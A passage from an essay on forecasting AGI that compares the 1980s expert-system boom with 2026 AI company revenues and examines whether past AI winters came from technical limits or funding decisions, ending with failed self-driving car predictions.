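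Even Japan's decision was only partly a judgement about AI. JIPDEC wanted the country to lead in some field of technology instead of catching up with others, and to gain bargaining power abroad. Those can be good reasons for a government to fund a project that will probably fail.

The spending mattered for the fourth test because it raised the inputs, whatever the reason for it, but it did not make them sufficient. If a person-year cost $100,000, the whole Strategic Computing budget would have bought 10,000 person-years, one sixtieth of what it would have taken to cover every occupation at XCON's rate. The race had no bearing on the other tests until the projects produced results. In 1984 Severo Ornstein and his co-authors criticized the American plan for its "unwarranted optimism", and other observers noticed that it depended on breakthroughs arriving on schedule. A forecaster in 1984 could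 reasonably have expected somewhat faster progress, but had no new reason to restart the clock.

Governments are again competing over AI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, most of it from companies, three weeks after President Trump had presented a $500 billion private plan for American data centres. Japan has at least avoided ICOT's hardware mistake. RIKEN, its national research institute, worked on the basic design of its next supercomputer, FugakuNEXT, with Fujitsu and NVIDIA until February 2026, and NVIDIA already sells AI chips around the world. RIKEN (2025) says scientists need more varied computing partly because generative AI is advancing rapidly. That is a sensible response, but the forecast already includes this progress, so counting Japan's response as further evidence would count the progress twice. Public money also adds proportionally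 less now than it did in the 1980s, because private companies pay for the largest AI systems.

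## Does revenue separate a real new era from hype?

The fifth test is whether customers pay for what AI systems already do. Expert systems only partly pass. A few saved their owners a lot of money, but the companies that sold the technology stayed small and mostly unprofitable. Today's AI companies sell far more, even after allowing for inflation and economic growth, and one of them roughly covers its costs. This revenue makes the research more likely to continue, but it is weak evidence of how close AGI is.

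### Four kinds of money

People often give a single large figure for the size of an AI boom without specifying what kind of money it is:

- *Investment* is what governments, shareholders and companies spend in the hope of later returns.
- *Experimental sales* come from customers who are trying a product and could easily drop it.
- *Dependent sales* come from customers whose daily work would suffer without the product.
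- *Profit* is what remains after costs. It can pay for the next round of research without new investors.

A boom can have plenty of investment and experimental sales with very little dependence or profit. The expert-system boom came close to that.

### What expert systems earned

DEC depended on XCON. Russell and Norvig's textbook reports that by 1986 XCON was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year. If the 59 technical staff who maintained DEC's expert systems in 1989 cost $100,000 each per year, the upkeep came to about $6 million a year. XCON would then have been worthwhile even if the savings estimate was several times too high.

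Other AI systems succeeded too. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a study of the decade's AI start-ups, reports that American Express earned a return of 45 to 67% a year on a program that helped staff approve credit-card purchases. In 1984, a United Airlines employee told a small conference that the airline was gaining over $100 million a year from a system for pricing flights, an industry analyst recalls in *Software Memories*. The analyst assumed the employee had misspoken, but others there took the claim seriously.

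United built its own system, and DEC developed XCON with a university. Their gains were real, but they did not show up as sales for AI companies. Those sales were modest. The textbook has the AI industry reaching billions of dollars by 1988, but that total covers robots, vision systems and special hardware as well as expert systems. Phillips gives much lower figures, with expert-system sales of $74 million in 1985 and Lisp machine (computers built for Lisp) sales of $200 million in 1986. That year, forecasts of the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenue averaged around $400 million.

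The two accounts are consistent only if most of the "billions" came from products such as industrial robots or from large companies' spending on their own projects. Spending on in-house projects is investment, and Senator's estimate of it for 1985, $1 billion, is about six times what customers paid for expert systems and Lisp machines that year. The "billions" are therefore weak evidence of demand for expert systems.

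The best-known companies were small. In this table, the sales of the two hardware makers are calculated from Phillips's figures for market size and market share:

| Company | Product | Sales | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | Lisp machines | About $116 million (1986) | Bankrupt in 1993 |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | Lisp machines | About $26 million (1986) | Bankrupt in 1987 |
| IntelliCorp | Expert-system tools | $22 million (1989) | Profit of almost $1 million, in its last profitable year |
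| Teknowledge | Expert-system tools and consulting | $14 million (1988) | Loss of $10 million that year |

Investors had expected much more. When Teknowledge went public in 1986, they paid 81 times its yearly earnings per share. In the previous six months, half of its sales had come from services and only a quarter from software. A software company can supply another customer at almost no extra cost, but a consulting company has to hire more people.

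Many of the sales were also experimental. Phillips found that customers put very few of the decade's expert systems into use, and that Symbolics sold many machines to companies that didn't know what to do with them. Demand was partly artificial, and government money added to it. Many AI companies got into trouble in early 1987 when government interest declined.

### Why the Lisp machine market collapsed

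In Lisp, every piece of data carries a tag that records whether it is a number, a list or something else. This makes programs easy to write and change, but ordinary processors in the 1970s needed extra steps to check the tags. By 1974, MIT researchers had built a prototype computer with circuits for checking them. It also had windows and a mouse, which were rare at the time. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. began selling versions of it in the early 1980s, and Texas Instruments and Xerox followed with their own Lisp machines.

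Like ICOT's computers, Lisp machines had few buyers to share the cost of each new design. Symbolics made only 1,000 to 2,000 of its main model. A new processor that cost $20 million to design would add at least $10,000 to the price of each one, but only $100 if the cost were spread over 200,000 ordinary workstations.

By the mid-1980s, a Sun workstation running Lisp software cost about half as much as a Symbolics machine. Tom Knight, who had designed the original Lisp machine at MIT, told Phillips that the Symbolics was still much better for programmers. But the Symbolics did not connect easily to the computers that held a company's data, and Texas Instruments could afford to sell its own Lisp machines at a loss. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and by 1987 almost everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. Texas Instruments stopped making them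 in 1991.

The collapse could mean that customers had lost interest in AI or only that they had found cheaper computers for it. The sales of Lucid, which sold Lisp for ordinary workstations, help show which. If the old customers had simply switched machines, Lucid should have done well, but its revenue never exceeded $5 million a year. Software costs less than hardware, which explains part of the gap with the $200 million that customers had spent on Lisp machines. Some customers also moved to expert-system tools in more common languages. One maker, Neuron Data, had more than ten thousand licensees. So some demand survived, but a forecaster who had measured it by Lisp machine sales would have badly overestimated it.

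### What AI companies earn in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 when it filed to go public, and added its third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. Its results leave out some costs, including stock-based pay. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
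|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic, operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI, revenue | | About 6.7 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI, adjusted operating result | | −10.1 | −10.9 |

The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), with the first quarter calculated by subtraction. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion. Its operating loss over the first nine months of 2026 was about $1.3 billion, or 4% of revenue. In 2025 it was more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

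Headlines reported a far larger loss, about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 alone. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains that most of this is an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money that lenders could exchange for shares, so when the company's value rose, the value of what it owed them rose too. Anthropic paid no cash for this, and its business brought in about $3.5 billion more cash in those six months than it spent, including equipment purchases.

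The third-quarter loss also needs adjusting for a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. The quarter also included $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs considerably more than capacity under long contracts. This is an ordinary cost of growing fast, so it should stay in the calculation.

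OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its losses grew even as revenue rose by about half from one quarter to the next. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) that the third-quarter loss excludes another $2.6 billion in stock compensation. With that included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

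OpenAI's growth has also become less certain. In October, it put its annualised revenue, the yearly total implied by its current pace, at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure had not risen two months later.

Neither company's revenue shows how much others are spending to supply it. Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital goods in the first half of 2026, because it mostly rents computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft, which buy the chips and related equipment that make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic has instead promised to pay about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That averages about $45 billion a year, less than its current sales of $68 billion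 a year, but Tully calculates that it can't cancel $441 billion of that if sales fall. The makers of Lisp machines got into similar trouble on a smaller scale. Symbolics, for example, signed ten-year office leases in 1986, expecting growth that never came.

### Do the customers depend on it?

More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the past year, up from 950 a year earlier. About 250 paid more than $10 million, an amount few companies would spend on an experiment.

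Rijo also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. This measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same customers paid a year ago, normally counting those who have left as paying nothing. At 900%, customers who spent $1 million a year ago now spend $9 million on average. Judging only by their total sales, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge had nothing like this. But a company can spend more on a product every month and still be experimenting with it. Customers who really depended on the product would keep paying through a recession or after a price rise, and Anthropic's large sales are too recent to have been tested in this way. So far its prices have been falling. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and contract discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

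Senator cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. If "failing" meant that customers stopped paying, the finding would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts. Suppose 100 customers start pilots of the same size and 95 of them quit. The remaining five would have to increase their spending twentyfold to keep total sales level, and 180-fold to produce a retention of 900%. More likely, many companies keep paying though they can't yet show higher profits, or Anthropic's customers do better than most. The finding also dates from 2025, before most of the growth in Anthropic's sales. It is still a reason not to treat revenue as a measure of how useful the systems are.

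### How the two booms compare in size

The next table converts the older figures to 2026 dollars using US consumer prices, which have roughly tripled since 1985, and compares each figure with US GDP in the same year. The 2026 comparison uses a GDP of $32 trillion.

| | Amount at the time | In 2026 dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-system sales, 1985 | $74 million | $0.2 billion | 0.002% |
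| Lisp machine sales, 1986 | $200 million | $0.6 billion | 0.004% |
| AI industry sales, about 1990 | $400 million | $1 billion | 0.007% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI sales, at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | $108 billion | $108 billion | 0.34% |
| Investment in AI, 1985 | $1 billion | $3 billion | 0.02% |
| Corporate investment in AI, 2024 | $252 billion | $270 billion | 0.9% |

The investment figures are Senator's, and the 2024 figure is worldwide, so comparing it with American GDP makes it look larger than it should. Anthropic and OpenAI also have customers outside the United States, but they are only two companies. Together they sell about a hundred times as much in constant dollars as the whole AI industry did around 1990, or about fifty times as much as a share of GDP. Even if the textbook's "billions" meant $2 billion of real AI sales in 1988, the two companies' sales would still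 be about nine times larger as a share of GDP.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

A more serious objection is that some of the revenue is investors' own money coming back to them. Suppose Google invests $1 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends it on Google's computing. Google's sales rise by $1 billion although no outside customer has bought anything. This could happen on a large scale. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that a group including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to put $26 billion into Anthropic's share sale, more than a third of the $68.5 billion it could raise. Google, Nvidia and AMD also supply Anthropic's computing systems, as does Amazon. Google and Amazon each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion.

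But an arrangement like this inflates the suppliers' sales, not Anthropic's revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion from customers and had $17.5 billion in expenses, so it could have paid its suppliers almost entirely from sales. The objection is stronger against OpenAI, whose revenue covered less than half of its costs.

Investors and customers overlapped more in the 1980s. Carnegie Group, another maker of expert-system tools, sold shares to DEC, Ford, Texas Instruments, Boeing and the telephone company US West, and then built custom software for them. This work made up most of its revenue, and by 1989 the company had never made a profit. Some of Anthropic's investors are also its customers, and some start-ups pay for AI with money from venture capitalists. Sales to both groups could shrink quickly if investors became nervous, but these customers can hardly account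 for most of the 11,900 large ones.

### Railways, canals and the internet

A sharp fall in today's revenue would not prove that the technology had failed. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how American railway companies borrowed heavily to build new lines, and how many went bankrupt when investors stopped buying their bonds, which led to the panic of 1873. Internet companies crashed in a similar way around 2000. People kept using railways and the internet, and both eventually transformed the economy. Investors had been wrong about how soon the returns would come and who would earn them.

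EconoFact also mentions canals, which may be a better comparison for AGI forecasters. Canals carried goods for paying customers until railways replaced them. Language models could likewise earn a great deal of money and still be replaced by another method before anyone builds AGI. Forecasters could not tell this from revenue beforehand, because customers pay for what a system does now.

In December 2025, EconoFact described income from the use of AI software as "quite limited". Anthropic's sales since then have made that judgement out of date. EconoFact also warned that profits could disappear if AI becomes a standard commodity. That warning still applies, and Anthropic's price cuts are consistent with it. If those profits did disappear, companies using AI could prosper while those developing it cut their research.

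### A model in which bigger markets crash harder

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, offer a mathematical reason why a large market is no protection against a crash. For each technology, their model tracks supply, demand and investment:

**change in supply = b × investment − d × supply**

**change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand / market size) − a × supply × demand**

**change in investment = a × supply × demand − c × investment**

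The letters are fixed rates. Investment creates supply, which uses up demand by satisfying it. Each sale attracts new investment. When the unmet demand runs out, sales fall, investment dries up and supply shrinks. Demand then recovers towards the market's size, and the process can start again.

If investors respond mildly to sales (a low *a*), the swings die out. If *a* is above a threshold, they continue indefinitely. In Roman and Bertolotti's formula, this threshold is inversely proportional to the market's size. With their standard values, the swings persist once *a* times the market size exceeds about 0.5, so the threshold is 0.005 at a market size of 100 and 0.001 at 500. A response mild enough for the swings to die out in a small market can therefore cause lasting booms and busts in a large one.

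The full model has ten technologies. Strong demand for one enlarges the markets of its neighbours, as better chips enlarge the market for AI software, and by assumption these markets never shrink. If these markets grow slowly, demand overshoots once and then settles. If they grow five times as fast and investors respond in the same way, the result is irregular booms and busts. A larger market lets demand recover faster after a bust, which draws in more investment and produces a larger oversupply. The booms and busts generally get bigger until demand collapses to zero.

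Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's values to illustrate these patterns, not to match the AI industry, and they do not claim that a winter is inevitable. As evidence, they note that the swings resemble the trade in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people bought and sold in a brief craze. But the model has no term for whether a technology works, so it would treat railways and NFTs alike. It gives a reason to doubt that today's sales will keep growing smoothly, but it can't show whether a crash would end the research or only interrupt it.

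### What sales can tell a forecaster

Anthropic's accounts offer some comfort to anyone who doubts that governments or investors will stay patient. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. If investors stopped putting in money, it could keep training models for some time. AI research in 1965 and Teknowledge in 1988 could not have kept going that way without new funding.

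But a company can survive even if its research doesn't. Inference, a rival of Teknowledge, had trouble winning DARPA contracts and found private customers instead, which helped it through the cuts of 1987. It ended up making software for call centres, and IntelliCorp turned to business-planning software. Both companies survived by following their customers away from AI. That commercial pressure is weaker today, because a more general model is also a better product. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, which would put the company's revenue directly into research that could lead to AGI.

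None of this shows that AGI is near. XCON paid for itself even though its rules were useless for any other job, and a language model can likewise be worth billions for writing software without being able to do most other work. If AGI existed, buyers would probably spend an amount on it comparable to what they now pay people. US employers pay their workers roughly $16 trillion a year, and the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI are less than 1% of that. This comparison is loose, because competition could make AGI very cheap. The part of Anthropic's filing that bears most directly on AGI is its warning that the company may soon see "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its own research.

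The revenue also came late. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2025 were only a twelfth of their present quarterly level, so someone who restarted the clock in 2012 could not have cited them. A forecaster in 1985 could already cite XCON's savings, yet expert systems did not lead to AGI.

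## Did the winters come from technical limits or from funding decisions?

If a boom ended because its methods stopped improving, it was a false regime, and restarting the clock for it was a mistake. If funders withdrew for other reasons, the cuts only slowed the research, and the lean years are weaker evidence that AGI is hard. Davidson's option of counting trials by researchers' work automatically gives those years less weight. Suppose researchers have put in 10,000 person-years so far. A year with 500 people at work adds 5%, or about five trials, and a year with 250 adds half as many.

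Technical limits and funding decisions are hard to separate as causes, because funders usually cut a field when its results disappoint them. The cases where funding and results moved in different directions are the most informative.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In October 1963 the US agencies funding machine translation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In April 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Labs, the skeptic whom Minsky had tried to win over in 1961. In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, ALPAC concluded that no machine could translate general scientific text without human editing, and that none would do so soon.

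Part of the evidence was a test in which people read Russian papers that the Air Force's system had translated. The table compares their results with those of readers who had ordinary human translations:

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
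| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

After eight years of work, a machine translation project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output. Translating this way took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

About half of ALPAC's report dealt with whether anyone needed machine translation. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The country spent roughly $22 million a year on translation, so even a perfect machine could not have saved much. These were good reasons for a government agency to stop funding the research, but they had no bearing on whether machine translation was possible. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, adds that the committee considered only the American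 government's need to translate Russian documents and ignored businesses and other languages.

ALPAC wanted the science to continue. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. That was more per year than machine translation had received. ALPAC put the translation total at $20 million over ten years, and Hutchins thinks only $12 or $13 million of it went to American research. Pierce wanted large projects because work with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive", but four years later Minsky and Papert committed their laboratory to micro-worlds.

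The ALPAC report's negative finding had far more influence than its recommendation. By Hutchins's account, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, though Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Some projects had already closed by 1964, so the decline began before the report. Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions still working on the problem.

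Machine translation did face a technical limit in 1966. The next big advance came in the late 1980s, when IBM's speech researchers applied their statistical methods to translation, according to Communications of the ACM. Those methods needed huge collections of machine-readable text and much faster computers, so more funding for the methods of 1966 would probably not have brought the advance much sooner.

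### The Mansfield Amendment

During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military had too much influence over university research. In November 1969, a clause named after Senator Mike Mansfield in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Defense Department from spending that year's money on research that lacked "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". AI research was vulnerable to the rule because ARPA, the department's research agency, paid for most of it.

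GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* that the Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. One was the Navy's research on preventing tooth decay, disqualified because most sailors did not serve for long. About half of the disqualified projects had funds for that year, totalling $8.8 million, or 2% of the research budget. ARPA interpreted the law more broadly and disqualified nothing. GAO thought ARPA had been too lenient, and questioned a $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists.

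The law may have had some effect beyond these figures. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the department was also stopping projects that used money from earlier years, although the law did not require it to. But the strict test lasted less than a year. Its replacement, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970), required only "a potential relationship" to a military function, as judged by the Secretary of Defense.

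In Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, just before the supposed first winter. But the statutes are from 1969 and 1970, so the law cannot have caused a sudden collapse in 1974.

It did contribute to a slower change in how ARPA oversaw AI research. According to the National Research Council, Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI its own budget line. Officials then had to justify it to the Pentagon and Congress, and they asked researchers for interim reports and more tangible results. Yet funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell.

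### DARPA's speech programme

In 1971, two years after the Mansfield Amendment, Roberts began a $3 million-a-year AI programme to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. Its budget was about four times what MIT's Project MAC had been spending on AI. Roberts went ahead against the advice of a committee chaired by Pierce. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but his own advisers, who included Newell, proposed 1,000 words on a restricted subject, from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room.

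Five years later, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the advisers' targets and may have exceeded them. No one could be certain, because DARPA (formerly ARPA) and the researchers had not agreed beforehand how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers believed the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled a planned five-year extension. Licklider later said that the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced a device conspicuous enough to save it.

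Funding ended here while the method was still improving, and the research continued elsewhere. During the programme, James and Janet Baker developed a statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon based on how likely words are to follow one another. They took it to IBM in 1975 and later founded Dragon Systems. In 1997 the company began selling a program that recognised 23,000 words of continuous speech on a personal computer.

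The Bakers' program at IBM had taken about an hour to decode one sentence. To keep up with a speaker, it would have had to finish in about four seconds, which requires a speed-up of 900 times, or about ten doublings. If computer speed doubled every two years, a program that took an hour in the late 1970s would be fast enough in the late 1990s. The match with Dragon's date is partly luck, since Dragon's program ran on a much smaller machine and had a larger vocabulary and better methods. Still, slow computers seem to explain more of the delay than the eight-year gap in DARPA's large-scale work on speech, which ended in 1984.

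When DARPA returned, it agreed on the tests with researchers in advance and held them every year. The best techniques therefore spread quickly, though critics thought this also narrowed the range of ideas people tried.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey, which Lighthill and colleagues published with several replies in 1973, divides AI into three categories:

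- *Category A, advanced automation*, covers programs that do useful work, such as recognising printed characters or inferring chemical structures.
- *Category C, studies of the central nervous system*, covers computer models that help biologists and psychologists explain brains and behaviour.
- *Category B, the bridge*, covers what Lighthill called building robots. These are machines or programs that imitate human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye, without doing a useful job.

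Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in categories A and C. He found much less in category B, and doubted that there was a good reason to do the work. His argument depends on this division, because without category B as a bridge between the other two, there is no separate field of AI, and the council could leave automation to engineers and the study of the brain to biologists and psychologists.

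His best technical point was that programs succeeded only when people had built a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem into them. He praised Dendral, the chemistry program, for using such knowledge, but saw the need for it as a serious setback for anyone hoping for general methods. XCON's builders later found that such knowledge could be expensive.

According to an overview published with the report, the council wanted an unbiased view at a time when Edinburgh's AI researchers were pressing for an American computer. Haigh writes instead that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If Haigh is right, the decision to cut funding is poor evidence that British AI had reached a technical limit, although Lighthill's technical arguments could still be correct.

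McCarthy objected that the three categories had no place for AI's main scientific work, which was to study how information and problem solving are structured, whether in an animal or a machine. As one example, Lighthill had pointed out that ordinary control engineering had already produced an automatic aircraft landing system that did better than pilots. McCarthy replied that this system depended on radio signals and a runway that was certain to be clear, and that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it would require AI.

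That was a fair reply, but no AI program of 1973 could land on a dirt strip either. McCarthy also criticized the field, which he judged "only moderately successful". He complained that many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He also noted that the inventors of general schemes such as GPS had published predictions that failed. He and Lighthill therefore disagreed less about the results than about whether slow progress on a hard problem was a reason to stop.

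The Lighthill report damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. In the United States, a Defense Department panel that included leading AI researchers raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. Saul Amarel, who later worked at DARPA, said Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

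Britain cut most of its support for AI research. The main American laboratories kept theirs, but their researchers, including Danny Hillis at MIT, still found that their methods failed on larger problems. So the British cuts probably did not end a line of work that was about to succeed.

### Was there a first winter at all?

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. The AI group within the ACM, the American computer scientists' association, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its annual growth rate rose from roughly 19% to 23% in what are supposed to be the worst years of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one in eleven of its members belonged to the AI group.

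These membership figures measure interest, not how much research was going on or who paid for it. A member might have been a student or an engineer who only wanted the newsletter. Haigh accepts that the few famous laboratories may have suffered when DARPA attached more conditions to its money. He thinks their experience shaped the usual story because their researchers and graduates were the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches.

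Those laboratories matter more than the membership list for judging whether AI was approaching human-level ability, because they dominated the research. The founders of AI and their former students gave six of the nine invited papers at the main international conference of 1977. But the National Research Council found that the laboratories' DARPA funding hardly fell, which supports Haigh on this point too. The clearest American losses were in translation, robotics and speech.

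If Haigh is right that there was no general winter, the case for having restarted the clock in the 1960s gets weaker. Defenders of symbolic AI could not then blame a winter for the field's slow progress after 1970, and the more likely explanation is that the methods did not work on larger problems.

### A theory of joint barriers

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar try to say in mathematical terms what such a ceiling consists of. They distinguish three limits:

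- *Representation:* the method cannot express the right answer, as a perceptron with a single layer cannot express exclusive-or.
- *Computation:* a right answer exists, but finding it takes too long.
- *Statistics:* there are too few examples to guarantee that what the program has learned will hold for new cases.

A method is in a "winter regime" if at least two of these limits apply at once, given the data and computing power that researchers can realistically get. The combination matters because escaping one limit can make another worse. For example, adding layers to a perceptron removes the limit on what it can represent, but the larger network is harder to train and, according to the theory, needs more examples.

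Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar call this kind of fragility a necessary but not sufficient condition for a collapse. They do not claim that theorems caused the winters, and they allow that economics, hardware and the habits of research communities may have contributed.

Even this modest version has problems. For the first winter, they take the limit of representation from perceptrons and much of the limit of computation from symbolic search. These were rival methods, so neither was bound by both limits. Their definition also counts a method as limited if training is intractable in the worst case and the available statistical guarantees are useless in practice. Both are still true of deep learning, so a literal reading would put today's language models in a winter regime. They reply that scaling laws have turned the statistical limit from a hard barrier into a smooth curve. That is a good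 reason to think deep learning is different, but it is a measurement and not part of their definition.

The theory also can't explain why the winters came when they did. Expert systems had the same limits in 1985, when they were attracting heavy investment, as in 1990, when they were not. The theory is more useful as a list of what to check in a new method.

### The second downturn

The late 1980s are easier to judge, because results disappointed people while funding continued. Federal spending on AI research rose until at least 1988. The Fifth Generation project and Cyc also kept their funding for years without producing anything close to general intelligence.

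In Communications of the ACM, Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables and came to market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, went through impressive prototypes and reached customers through start-ups with close ties to universities. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, so customers were willing to pay for new software. But customers gave up on expert systems because a product meant to replace experts required them to hire new ones to maintain it. The comparison isn't perfect, since nearly every company has records to store and far fewer have expertise that fits into rules.

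Expert systems also survived. The National Research Council cites late-1990s estimates of more than 12,000 in use and a North American market of about $250 million a year, more than three times 1985 sales, not adjusted for inflation. But people stopped expecting them to grow into something more general.

The cuts then spread to research that had not failed. Grants for AI became harder to get, and the DARPA budget that included some of its basic AI research fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. Good work continued. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which record how likely each fact is given certain others and update those likelihoods when new evidence arrives. Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, they follow the laws of probability. By about 1992, statistical methods had also displaced hand-written rules in research on parsing sentences.

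Haigh thinks the slump even helped, because the loss of faith in the dominant approach made room for others. That may be true of Pearl's work, but it is harder to believe about neural networks, because more researchers might have solved the vanishing gradient problem sooner. Computers were still far too slow for a network like AlexNet, though, so the lost time was probably years rather than decades.

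In the second downturn, expert systems reached their technical limits, and investors and customers withdrew after noticing this. Progress on neural networks and other statistical methods slowed partly because funding was short, so a forecaster should count those years as somewhat weaker evidence that AGI is hard.

### What a funding shock could do now

Haigh gives three reasons why early AI depended heavily on a few government agencies: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had almost nothing to sell. The first two are true again, but AI companies now have products to sell. Anthropic nearly covers its costs from sales and OpenAI does not, so a loss of investor confidence would hurt OpenAI much more.

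By a rough calculation, if developers stopped increasing their spending, the computation used to train large systems would grow 4-fold over four years instead of 256-fold. That computation has doubled about every six months since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. With flat spending, they could rely only on cheaper hardware, which is assumed here to double the computation they get for each dollar every two years. By Kaplan's formula, the error of language models would then fall by 7% over the four years instead of 24%. If developers cut their spending by three quarters, they would need those four years just to return to the present level of computation.

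Better methods would limit the damage, although finding and testing them also takes computing power. Developers would also still have their trained models. Speech recognition similarly survived the loss of its DARPA programme because IBM kept funding it and computers kept getting faster.

The reason for the shock would matter more to a forecaster than its size. If investors left because of a recession or high interest rates while each increase in computation was still bringing the expected improvement, the forecaster would have reason to expect AGI later, but not to move the start date. If the improvements stopped first and investors left afterward, as happened with expert systems, the case for having restarted the clock would be in doubt.

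## What does the stall in self-driving cars show about the deep learning era?

Investors have already lost confidence in one major application of deep learning. Between about 2018 and 2022, many companies that had promised driverless cars within a few years postponed them, sold their projects or closed. Driverless cars did arrive, but several years late and in far fewer places than the companies had predicted.

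### What the companies promised

DARPA helped start the industry with three races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entry covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 six vehicles finished a course through mock city streets with other traffic. Google hired some of the leading engineers and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo.

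The promises came soon after. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself.

| Year | Who | Prediction | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 |
| 2013 | Nissan | Several affordable self-driving models on sale | 2020 |
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | His 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence | About 2019 |
| 2016 | Ford | Mass-produced robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 |
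| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 |
| 2017 | General Motors (GM) | A robotaxi service in big cities | 2019 |
| 2019 | Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 |

Brin's prediction came closest, and the others failed outright. Waymo began giving selected people rides around Phoenix in 2017, but with an employee behind the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by American insurers' road-safety institute.

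All these people were competing for investors, customers or engineers, which is a reason to discount what they said. But they could also point to real progress. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and were in only 11 crashes, though trained operators sat ready to take over.

### The retreat

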